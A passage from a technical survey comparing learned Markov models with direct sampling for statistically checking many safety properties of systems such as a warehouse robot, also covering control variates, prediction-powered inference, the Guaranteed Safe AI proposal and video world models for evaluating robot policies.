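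If the features omit something important, the model treats different situations as identical. Suppose each row of the best linear model is off by up to 0.01 in total variation. By the replacement argument, its errors over ten steps can reach 0.10, twice the team's allowance, and more data cannot reduce them because no choice of μ fits the robot.

### Choosing samples for a known list

A team that knows its properties and policies in advance can also decide where to collect data. Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, work out how to do this when the learner must estimate the value of every listed policy, for every reward listed with it, from every starting state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. When δ is very small, the number of steps their algorithm needs is at most about ln(1/δ) times the largest value of

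γ²ρ² / (ε²(1 − γ)²ω)

over the listed policies and rewards and all states. Here ρ measures how much the outcome of the next step matters: it is the largest gap between the value of one possible next state and the average over all of them. The share of steps that the learner spends on that state and action is ω.

Suppose there are ten states, with one action in each. At a blind junction, ρ is 0.4, because the next state largely decides whether the robot collides. In the other nine states, ρ is 0.05. If the learner visits all ten equally often, the largest ρ²/ω is 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. If it visits each state in proportion to ρ², ρ²/ω is 0.1825 in every state. The learner then needs about a ninth as much data, provided the robot can visit the states in those proportions.

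The formula also shows that each state and action needs only enough samples for the property that is most sensitive there, because those samples serve all the other properties. A new property needs no extra samples if its ρ at every state and action is no larger than the largest ρ among the existing properties. Policies share fewer samples, because two policies that choose different actions in a state need samples of both actions.

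The algorithm, MR-NaS, repeatedly estimates the transition table, computes the best way to divide its time, and moves accordingly. Russo and Pacchiano tested it on four small environments with three policies in each. It was accurate in all of them, while two competing methods had mixed results.

The algorithm saves samples mainly by choosing where to sample, and much less by lowering how certain it has to be. Its stopping rule replaces ln(1/δ) with a threshold that also contains a term for the size of the table. For the robot with four actions, that term is at least 99 × 400 = 39,600, while ln(1/δ) is about 3. At ordinary confidence levels, the algorithm therefore still needs enough samples for confidence in a whole transition table, even if the list contains only one property. The theory also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which is false for a robot that stops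 permanently after a collision.

Data collected for one list of policies may be almost useless for another. If none of the policies on the list takes a certain action, the algorithm rarely tries it. In a state it has visited n times, the algorithm makes a random move with probability 1/n. After a million visits, it has made about 14 random moves there, or three or four for each of the robot's four actions. A policy that relies on the untried or rarely tried action would need new runs.

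## Experiments comparing learned Markov models with direct sampling

The resource requirements given so far come from theorems and worked examples, many of which allow for the worst case. A few groups of researchers have tried both learned models and direct sampling on the same systems. They mostly chose small systems with known transition probabilities, so they could compute the correct answers and measure each method's error.

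Many of their learners have to infer the states as well as the probabilities, which is harder than the warehouse team's task. The team can see which of its 100 states the robot is in, but these learners are given only a label, such as what a screen displays, and several states can share a label.

### How a state-merging learner works

A state-merging learner starts from the stored runs and simplifies them:

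1. Arrange the runs in a tree. Each node stands for one history, the sequence of labels so far, and holds the number of runs that began that way.
2. Make the root the first state of the model.
3. Take the next node and compare it with each state found so far. It matches a state if they have the same label, similar frequencies for the next label, and matching nodes further down the tree.
4. If the node matches a state, merge it and everything after it into that state. Otherwise, make it a new state.
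5. When no nodes are left, turn the counts into transition probabilities.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Learning probabilistic models for model checking*, illustrate the merging with 917 runs of a contract-signing protocol. At the start, neither party has the other's signature. After one step, 900 runs are still in that state, and in 8 runs (0.9%) one particular party has obtained a signature. Of the 900, another 2 (0.2%) reach that second state one step later. If the learner treats the difference between these rates as chance variation, it merges the two nodes and estimates a single rate of 10/1,817, or 0.55%. The merged state has a transition back to itself, so the model can produce runs longer than any in the data.

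Merging combines data from different histories, which makes the estimates more precise if those histories lead to the same state. If they don't, the merged model is wrong about both. The user sets how large a difference the learner tolerates when merging.

### Sixty-one properties of a slot machine

The developers of IOalergia, a state-merging learner for decision processes, tested it on a simulated slot machine with a three-round and a five-round version. In each round, the player spins one of three reels, which then shows a bar or an apple. Two or three bars win a prize. The player can also press "stop", which ends the game half the time and otherwise gives two extra rounds. The machine has 103 states in the first version and 161 in the second, but only 31 labels, because the display doesn't show how many rounds the player has used.

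The developers generated runs by choosing actions at random. They then estimated 61 properties in linear temporal logic, asking in each case for the highest probability that any policy could achieve. They compared the learned model with the unmerged tree, whose probabilities are simply the frequencies observed after each history. Neither was more accurate overall, but they made different mistakes:

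| Property | True probability | Raw-data tree | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rare events | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0 | Small positive values |
| Some impossible events, three-round game | 0 | 0 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| One certain event, five-round game | 1 | 1 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Game lasts at least nine steps, five-round game | 0.5 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

The tree misses rare events partly because the actions were random, so few runs match all of a policy's choices. The learned model, like any transition table, can combine parts of different runs. But when the learner merges two states that aren't quite the same, the model can join the start of one run to an ending that could never follow it, which gives an impossible event a positive probability.

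The developers measured errors by KL divergence, which is infinite if a method gives probability zero to something that can happen. For the six rare events, the learned model's error was between 0.001 and 0.01. If the true probability is 0.01, an estimate of 0.015 gives an error of about 0.001, and an estimate of 0.03 gives about 0.01. The model's estimates were therefore roughly the right size but not exact. The tree's estimates of zero would also meet the warehouse team's standard, since they are all within 0.05 of the true probabilities. Reporting an upper limit along with a count of zero would keep a team from treating a rare failure as impossible.

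The estimates for long games were much worse. To last nine steps in the five-round game, the player has to press "stop" once and survive, so the best possible chance is 0.5. Both methods still estimated it at above 0.9 with 320,000 observed labels. The tree's estimate is probably too high because the search for the best policy favours histories where the few recorded presses of "stop" all happened to succeed. The learned model would let the game continue without any press if it merged states that differ only in the number of rounds used.

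Eight of the 61 properties concern the length of the game. The developers left these out of their charts of average error because the large errors would have hidden the results for the others. The same model was therefore accurate for many properties and very inaccurate for a few, which is possible whenever a model has no uniform guarantee. The developers' proof also covers only one property at a time. It shows that the model's estimate for any given property approaches the true value as the amount of data grows, but not how much data this takes.

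In a second experiment, on clusters of workstations that break down and are repaired, the learned models did better than the tree, most clearly for properties with long deadlines. The recorded runs stopped at random, after 50 observations on average, so some ended before the deadline. The tree contains no data on what would have happened next, but the model can continue the run from its last state.

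### Savings in computing time

Checking all 61 slot-machine properties took a few seconds on the learned model and several hours on the tree. Much of this gap comes from PRISM, the model checker the developers used. PRISM is designed for systems with a compact, regular description and handles a tree of tens of thousands of unrelated nodes poorly. The developers call their way of checking the tree very inefficient and do not treat that running time as a fair measurement.

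The claimed saving comes from reusing the learned model for many properties. Building the tree takes about as long as one efficient pass through the data, and merging its nodes takes about as long again. Each property then needs only a calculation on a small model. If learning takes as long as two passes and the later calculations take almost no time, the model takes as long as direct sampling for two properties and is about thirty times faster for 61.

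This saving is only in computing time. Both methods used the same stored runs and neither was more accurate overall, so the experiment does not show that learning a model generally requires fewer runs.

How much time a learned model saves also depends on how the team does its direct checks. A program that tests every property as it reads each run, as MultiVeStA does, needs only one pass through the data. If simulation is slow, as in the economic model that Vandin and colleagues studied, even repeated passes through the stored results add little to the total time. A learned model saves the most time when runs are plentiful and quick to generate and the list of properties is long.

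### Equal time for learning and sampling

*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) gives learning and direct sampling the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The test systems are Markov chains, mostly standard benchmarks such as protocols for anonymous messaging. The researchers tried a state-merging learner and one of their own, which starts with one state per label and splits states by trial and error. Their learner scores each candidate model by how well it fits the runs, minus a penalty for each extra state.

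Direct sampling gave significantly more accurate answers. The 2016 paper concludes cautiously that learning "might not be as effective", while the 2018 version states that sampling was always more accurate. The results for the contract protocol, where both learners gave the same answers, show the size of the difference:

| Version of the protocol | Property | True probability | Direct sampling | Learned models |
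|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Unfair to A | 0.5156 | 0.505 | 0.4961 |
| Smaller | Unfair to B | 0.4844 | 0.472 | 0.5039 |
| Larger | Unfair to A | 0.5005 | 0.525 | 0.4619 |
| Larger | Unfair to B | 0.4995 | 0.494 | 0.5381 |

The learned models are off by 4% to 8% of the true value, and direct sampling by 1% to 5%.

This comparison gives a learned model little chance to save time by being reused across many properties. The accuracy charts have one point for each configuration of a system, and the table for the contract protocol has two properties per version, so the time spent learning a model has to be made up on one or two properties. The sampler also seems to have drawn new runs for each property. The two true probabilities add up to 1, as they should if the protocol is always unfair to exactly one party. The sampled estimates add up to 0.977 and 1.019, but they would add up to 1 if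 both came from the same runs.

Checking 1,000 properties with half an hour of fresh sampling for each would take 500 hours, while learning the model would still take half an hour, plus the calculations. But if direct sampling reused the same runs for every property, half an hour of simulation would be enough for all 1,000, though the experiment tested neither case.

Giving both methods equal time also doesn't give them equal data, because the learner spends part of its time merging or splitting states while the sampler collects more runs. On a simulated gene network with 32 states, the researchers' own learner took 120 times as long to process ten times as much data. For a physical robot, a run might take minutes and processing takes little time by comparison, so a fair test would give both methods the same number of runs.

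The state-merging learner also did poorly at recovering the number of states. For a random chain with 8 states, it produced a model with 168 states from the smallest data set and 24 from the largest, while the other learner's model had 8 each time. For the anonymous-messaging protocol, its model grew from about 5,000 states to 16,000 as the data increased fivefold. Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to how such learners choose their merging setting. The search for the best-scoring setting assumes that the score has a single peak, but on several systems the score rose and fell repeatedly.

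Neither learner could handle the original contract protocol, which has dozens of variables. Learning would have taken days, so the researchers reduced each state to the two facts that the properties mention. A model learned this way can't be used to check properties that involve other facts, which removes the main reason for preferring one model to many separate checks.

On a protocol for retransmitting lost data, learning and sampling both gave estimates of zero for some very small probabilities. This is consistent with the slot-machine results, because a learned model can't recover a step that never appears in the runs.

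Learning had a clearer advantage on systems that the researchers couldn't restart. They learned models of three of the roughly 50 sensors in a water-treatment plant from one long record. The models assigned the actual next reading an average probability of at least 0.97 on data from another day. But the readings change slowly, so any model that predicts little change would score well. The test measures short-term prediction, so the models' probability for a dangerous sequence of readings could still be wrong.

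For gene networks with 1,024 states, the learned long-run probabilities had a mean squared error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.0002 per state, compared with an average state probability of only 0.001. If the errors are spread evenly over the states, they add up to a total variation distance of about 0.11, more than twice the warehouse team's allowance.

### Why small benchmarks favour learning

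These results may overstate how well the learned models perform, because small systems are easier to learn. Each action on the slot machine has at most two outcomes, while a row of the warehouse robot's table can have 100. In the equal-time tests, learning worked well on the 8-state chain, but its answers could be far off for larger systems.

The experiments also can't show how many properties must be checked before learning a model takes fewer samples than direct sampling, because none of them held both methods to the same uniform guarantee while adding properties. Bazille and colleagues came closest by comparing one property with all of CTL, though their guarantee has gaps.

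### When one property already needs a model

Researchers who sample from a Markov chain often know its probabilities and simulate it only because an exact calculation would take too long. Kueffner and colleagues point out, however, that the probabilities of decision processes are usually unknown and runs take a lot of resources, so the number of samples matters more than speed.

For a decision process, the two routes also overlap. To find the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy, a checker has to compare actions, and the practical way to do this is to learn part of the transition table. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, proceed as follows:

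1. Simulate a batch of runs, favouring actions that look best so far, and count the transitions.
2. Compute a lower limit on the probability of each observed transition.
3. Compute a range for the answer. The lower end assumes that all the unaccounted-for probability leads to failure, and the upper end assumes that it leads to the goal.
4. If the range is too wide, use it to guide another batch.

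Suppose an action leads to either the goal or a dead end, and five trials give one success and four failures. With a margin of 0.48, the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the chance of success is at most 0.68. After 500 trials, the range for the chance of success is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier algorithm that kept no transition counts would need more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

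Ashok and colleagues gave their algorithm 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmarks with between 7 and 83,153 states. Given the number of possible next states for each action, it narrowed the range to less than 0.01 on 15 of them. Without that information, it narrowed the range to less than 0.1 on only six and did not narrow it at all on five.

Eight of the successes were exact, which sampled probabilities alone could not achieve. The list of possible transitions must have determined the answer in those cases, for instance because some policy is certain to reach the goal. Those eight results therefore show how useful it is to know the possible transitions, but not much about how many samples it takes to estimate their probabilities.

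### Fewer samples for the same guarantee

In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by up to a hundredfold. Part of the reduction comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with tighter confidence intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. They also estimate fewer probabilities. An action with one possible next state needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, since the probabilities add up to 1.

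Those savings help with any property, but others depend on which property is being checked. Suppose the robot can move between two aisles for any length of time before leaving, and is certain to get from either one to the other eventually. The exact probabilities of the moves inside the aisles then don't affect its best chance of ever reaching the charger, so a team that only wants to know this chance can ignore them. They would matter for a property such as reaching the charger within ten steps.

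In 2026, a method by Kueffner and colleagues needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method. This figure can't simply be multiplied by the one for the 2024 methods, because those get more out of a fixed dataset, while the 2026 methods are for sampling until the answer is precise enough.

Such a team has to divide its failure probability δ among many looks at the data. Ashok and colleagues halve the share at each round, which is sound but wasteful. After i rounds with n samples each of some action, the margin is about

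√((i · ln 2 + C) / (2ni)),

where C is a constant. Both the numerator and the denominator grow with i, so the margin never falls below √(ln 2 / (2n)). For an action that the robot tries 100 times per round, that limit is about 0.06, however long the team continues. Kueffner and colleagues prove in general that halving the share at evenly spaced rounds prevents the intervals from shrinking to zero. Ashok and colleagues used equal rounds of 10,000 simulations in their experiments. They also prove that a suitable schedule of rounds does reach any accuracy, but it requires an impractical number of simulations.

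Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate probability q, at odds that would be fair if q were correct. If q is correct, the chance that the gambler's stake ever grows to 1/δ times its original size is at most δ. The team can therefore discard every q against which the stake has grown that much, and can check after every sample while keeping the chance of ever discarding the correct q at or below δ. The same method works for a whole row of the table at once, so the team does not have to divide δ among the possible next states.

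These methods also provide a limited uniform guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limits on all the transition probabilities are correct at once, and so is any range computed from them, including the range for a property named later. But that later range may be too wide to be useful, because the algorithm stops once its answer for the original property is precise. On one benchmark with 27,766 states, Ashok and colleagues' algorithm found the exact answer after exploring 7% of them. For a property that depends on the other 93%, the range could be as wide as 0 to 1. If the team has also used optimizations that depend on the first property, it may have no limits at all for some transitions that affect the next one.

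## Learned models with errors that more data do not remove

The bounds for learned models assume that some transition table describes the robot exactly, so the team only has to estimate its entries. This assumption fails if the recorded states leave out something that affects the robot's future behavior. More data then brings the learned table closer to the best match those states allow, but that match still differs from the real robot.

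Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in half of all runs. On a wet floor the robot slips with probability 0.2 at each step, and on a dry floor it never slips. Its recorded state shows whether it has just slipped, but not whether the floor is wet. With unlimited data, the table puts the chance of a slip at 0.1 on the first step, 0.2 right after a slip, and about 0.089 after any other step. These are all correct averages, but the answers for whole runs can be far off:

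| Property of a ten-step run | True probability | From the table, with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Slips at the fifth step | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Slips at least once | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Slips at least three times | 0.16 | 0.09 |

All the real slips happen in the wet runs, but the table spreads them over all runs because its probabilities depend only on the current state. It therefore predicts too many runs with at least one slip and too few with several. A team that tests the table only on single steps will find no error.

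Let b be the total variation distance between the real distribution over runs and the distribution from this limiting table. In the example, b is at least 0.16. A confidence interval computed from the table narrows around 0.61 as more runs are added and eventually excludes the true value of 0.45.

Counting doesn't use the Markov assumption, so it avoids this error, provided the floor is wet as often during the test as it will be in use. The team could instead fix the table by recording whether the floor is wet, but they would first have to realise that the floor matters. Recording it also doubles the number of states, which could require up to four times as many runs by the rough S² estimate.

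### The floor and the crossover

If the team wants an error smaller than b, no amount of data makes the table accurate enough, so there is no crossover. If b is smaller than ε, only ε − b is left for sampling error. With b = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the sampling error can be at most 0.02, which takes about six times as many runs. The crossover with fresh runs then rises from about 1,300 properties to about 7,000.

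The team usually doesn't know b. It can compare the table's answers with the frequencies in new runs, but comparing 1,000 answers to within 0.05 takes 2,120 shared runs, and the team could use those runs to answer the 1,000 questions without the table.

### When the system changes

Suppose the warehouse resurfaces an aisle that covers five of the robot's 100 states. Only those five rows of the table need new data. By the sharper of the earlier bounds, relearning them takes 1.4 million transitions, compared with 28.6 million for the whole table. A program can then recompute every property. Checking 1,000 properties again by counting takes 2,120 new runs, or 21,200 transitions, which is still less data than it takes to restore the table's guarantee for every event.

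The table has a clearer advantage if the team only needs a pointwise guarantee. A table built from 738 runs averages 74 samples per row, so replacing five rows takes about 370 transitions if the robot can start in the aisle, compared with 7,380 for counting again.

Some changes are too small to require new checks. Under the earlier bound on rarely visited states, any property's probability can move by at most the sum, over all changed states, of the expected visits to each state times the change in its row. If the robot spends an average of 0.02 steps per run in the aisle and no row there changes by more than 0.5 in total variation, no probability moves by more than 0.01. The team can estimate the 0.02 from the stored runs and only has to recheck properties that were within 0.01 of their limits.

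A new motor may change every row, and the team would then have to replace both the table and the stored runs. Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That result may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

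Direct tests are unbiased only for the conditions they sample. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of only 16.9% for a driving controller in 1,152 simulated trials outside its training conditions. Controllers of this kind usually look highly reliable when developers test them under their training conditions, typically one road surface and one starting state.

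### One world model for many specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give strong guarantees for advanced AI, because test results are reliable only if the test conditions resemble those in use. They propose a family of methods called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves a limit on the probability of violating the specification. The world model corresponds to the robot's transition table, and the same model can serve many specifications.

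The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Learned models that people can test against scientific theories rank higher, followed by models that human experts have fully audited, and then models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics.

The world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. As the wet floor example shows, a single missing variable can undermine the guarantees for many specifications at once, even if every proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to this objection.

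A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least 0.999ⁿ over n steps. This lower bound is 99% for ten steps but 37% for 1,000, and someone still has to justify the figure of 0.001.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people and other hard-to-predict systems by listing their possible behaviours without probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover all of them. The robot's team could let the chance of a slip be anything from 0 to 0.2 at each step. This range includes the real robot's behaviour, so the guarantee is valid. But the team can prove only that the chance of at least one slip is at most 0.89, when the true figure is 0.45.

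The second reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs accurate predictions only of the outcomes its plan depends on, while a model used to check every specification has to be accurate about much more.

Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good argument for a model that experts can read, but a poor one for a neural simulator, whose assumptions are hidden in millions of learned parameters.

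### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach. The programme's original plan was for a "gatekeeper" that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to control the risks of other AI systems (ARIA, 2025).

The programme has since changed direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as revised in May 2026, Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning area, moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and verification, and made cybersecurity its first application. It is due to end in late 2027.

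The current plan focuses on reusing modelling tools and verified components, with less emphasis on a single model of the world. Its researchers want a common framework that can combine Markov processes, differential equations and other kinds of models. A shared database would store models, specifications and proofs together, and would check each addition without rechecking everything. ARIA's *Funded projects* page says that the theory teams aim to "soundly over approximate" many application domains. The slip range from 0 to 0.2 is an example of this approach, whose usefulness depends on how tight the ranges can be.

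To validate models, Ammann proposes both tools that help people find hidden assumptions and monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system is running. A monitor could detect the wet-floor error, since 55% of real runs contain no slip and the table predicts 39%. It would have to record the number of slips in each run, over enough runs to show the difference.

Starting with software makes modelling easier, because a program's code largely determines what it does. But the model can still differ from the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

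### Correcting a model with real runs

A team can use an inaccurate model and still avoid its error floor with a technique called a control variate. The team generates many predictions with the model, then uses a small number of real runs to estimate and remove the error.

Suppose the robot makes deliveries under varying conditions, such as different loads and numbers of people in the aisles. For real run i, let Fᵢ be 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, and let Gᵢ be the model's prediction for the same conditions. The team also computes Ḡ, the model's average prediction over a very large sample of conditions. With n real runs, the estimate is

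μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + βḠ,

where β is a weight. For example, suppose β = 1 and 12% of the real runs end in a collision, while the model predicts 20% for the same runs and 22% over all conditions. The estimate is 0.12 − 0.20 + 0.22 = 0.14. The model predicts 8 percentage points too many collisions in the paired runs, so the team subtracts 8 points from its overall average.

For any fixed β, the two terms that contain predictions cancel on average, so μ̂ is unbiased however bad the model is. If model runs are free, Ḡ has no sampling error and the variance is

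Var(μ̂) = (1/n) · [Var(F) − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²·Var(G)].

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to β is zero, at β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G). Substituting this value gives

Var(μ̂) = (1 − ρ²) · Var(F)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between F and G. With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the team needs about five times fewer real runs. With only k extra model runs, the factor is 1 − ρ²·k/(k + n), as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove.

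The model's predictions have to correlate with the outcomes of individual runs. If every run starts at the same dock under the same conditions, the transition table makes the same prediction for all of them, so the correlation ρ is zero and the model saves nothing. The model helps only if it can use information about a particular run to predict how that run will end.

High correlation is also hard to achieve for rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of real runs and the model predicts it in 1% of runs, but only half of the predicted failures occur. The model and reality agree in 99% of runs, yet ρ is only about 0.5, which reduces the number of real runs needed by about a quarter.

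### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a closely related statistical method for combining a few measurements that are hard to obtain with many predictions that are easy to produce, for instance with a neural network. It averages the predictions and uses the measurements to correct that average, which gives the formula above.

The basic version sets β = 1, which makes the estimate worse than real runs alone when the model is only weakly correlated with them. If F and G have the same variance, the variance factor is 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.2 for ρ = 0.9 but 1.4 for ρ = 0.3. *PPI++* (2023) instead chooses β from the data. If the predictions are useless, β should be close to zero and the estimate close to the ordinary average of the real measurements.

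The real runs used for the correction must be separate from those used to train the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the training data makes the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Bazille and colleagues showed that, for some properties, a learned Markov model can exactly reproduce the frequency recorded in its training runs. A correction based on those same runs would then be zero even if the model were badly wrong.

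*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator predictions with confidence sequences, which let a team check its results after every real trial. Its examples use synthetic data.

### Sharing the corrections across properties

The team can check each real run against every property on its list and compute a separate correction for each one. For a uniform guarantee, the number of real runs again grows with log N. By the usual normal approximation, with ε = δ = 0.05 and probabilities near one half, the team needs:

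| Properties | Real runs without a model | With ρ = 0.7 | With ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 196 | 73 |
| 100 | 1,212 | 618 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 1,645 | 839 | 313 |

The approximation is optimistic for so few runs, and the table assumes the same correlation for every property. In practice, the property with the lowest correlation may determine the total. If the model can't predict one of the 1,000 outcomes at all, that property may still need 1,645 real runs.

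Averaging the corrections across properties to save runs does not work, as the wet floor example shows. The table is 0.16 too high for "at least one slip" and 0.07 too low for "at least three", so the average correction is to subtract about 0.05. This lowers the estimate for "at least three slips" from 0.09 to 0.04, further from the true value of 0.16.

In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) prove that such averaging causes bias whenever the errors differ between tasks. They instead use the other tasks to learn how predictions relate to real measurements, then correct the adjusted predictions with the task's own data. For large samples, this improves on a well-chosen β only if the relationship is nonlinear, because β already accounts for a linear one.

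### Trials with cars and robots

Real robot trials are slow, and telling similar policies apart takes many of them. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy. A model whose results correlate with real ones at ρ = 0.9 would reduce that to about 68.

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on self-driving cars by reconstructing recorded drives in a simulator. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle from 138 intersection events with both real and simulated results and 781 with only simulated results. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real events for the same precision. The number of simulated events limited the improvement. With unlimited simulation, the formula gives a variance about 1% of that from the 138 real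 events alone.

The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 real trials, and the correlation between the real and simulated errors was only 0.07. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to about 0.6. But training the model used 50 of the 200 paired trials, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

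Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. In the first experiment, they gave a policy trained only on a tomato about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They scored it on each object from five starting positions and recreated the same tests in a physics simulator. The second experiment used a more general policy, called π₀, with varying objects and positions. Each estimate used 60 paired evaluations:

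| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows differ only by one difficult starting position. The simulator could predict that this position was harder, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easier positions. Badithela and colleagues also found that the intervals stopped narrowing after about 5,000 extra simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of real trials.

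At a correlation of 0.72, the ideal formula would save about half of the real evaluations. Badithela and colleagues saved less, partly because they used β = 1 and partly because their intervals are valid for any sample size. They caution that control-variate intervals based on an estimated variance can miss the true value more often than their stated error rate. In a test that used one simulator as the "real" world, adding simulated runs could make this problem worse.

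### Neural video models as simulators

A physics simulator needs a detailed model of every object. Some researchers instead use neural world models, which generate a video of what happens next from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements. Engineers can run a policy in such a model by feeding each generated image back to the policy.

Google DeepMind built a world model from its Veo video generator and compared it with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests of eight policies on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the model's eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most.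 New objects to pick up caused the largest drop, followed by new backgrounds, while added distractions had little effect.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. This figure can't be used as ρ in the variance formula because it is calculated from each policy's average success rate, whereas ρ is calculated from the outcomes of individual runs. A model that ranks policies perfectly may still be unable to predict which runs will fail. Its predicted success rates could also all be 20 points too low without reducing the correlation.

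Errors in the other direction are more dangerous for a safety check. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing video models often show a robot completing a task after a grasp that actually failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, measured against a physics simulator. The average bias was only 0.4 points because overestimates in some combinations offset underestimates in others. A team that needs each estimate to be within 5 points could not rely on the model alone.

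Running a world model takes few resources once it is built, but building it can take many. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models across 324,000 generated runs to find out what makes them reliable, then trained its own video model on more than 12,000 hours of data. That effort is easier to justify if the model can be used for many policies and tasks.

### Looking for unsafe behaviour in generated videos

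The Google DeepMind team also used its video model to search for unsafe behaviour that would be risky to provoke in reality. The team edited images to add hazards, then ran a policy in the resulting videos. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid with scissors on the keyboard, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour.

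This kind of search can be useful even with an inaccurate model, because a real test can confirm each suspected failure. A video in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence. The model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble simulating contact with small objects, which can matter for safety. The team gave examples of confirmed failures but did not estimate how many failures the videos missed. To do so, it would also have to run real tests in scenes where the videos looked safe.
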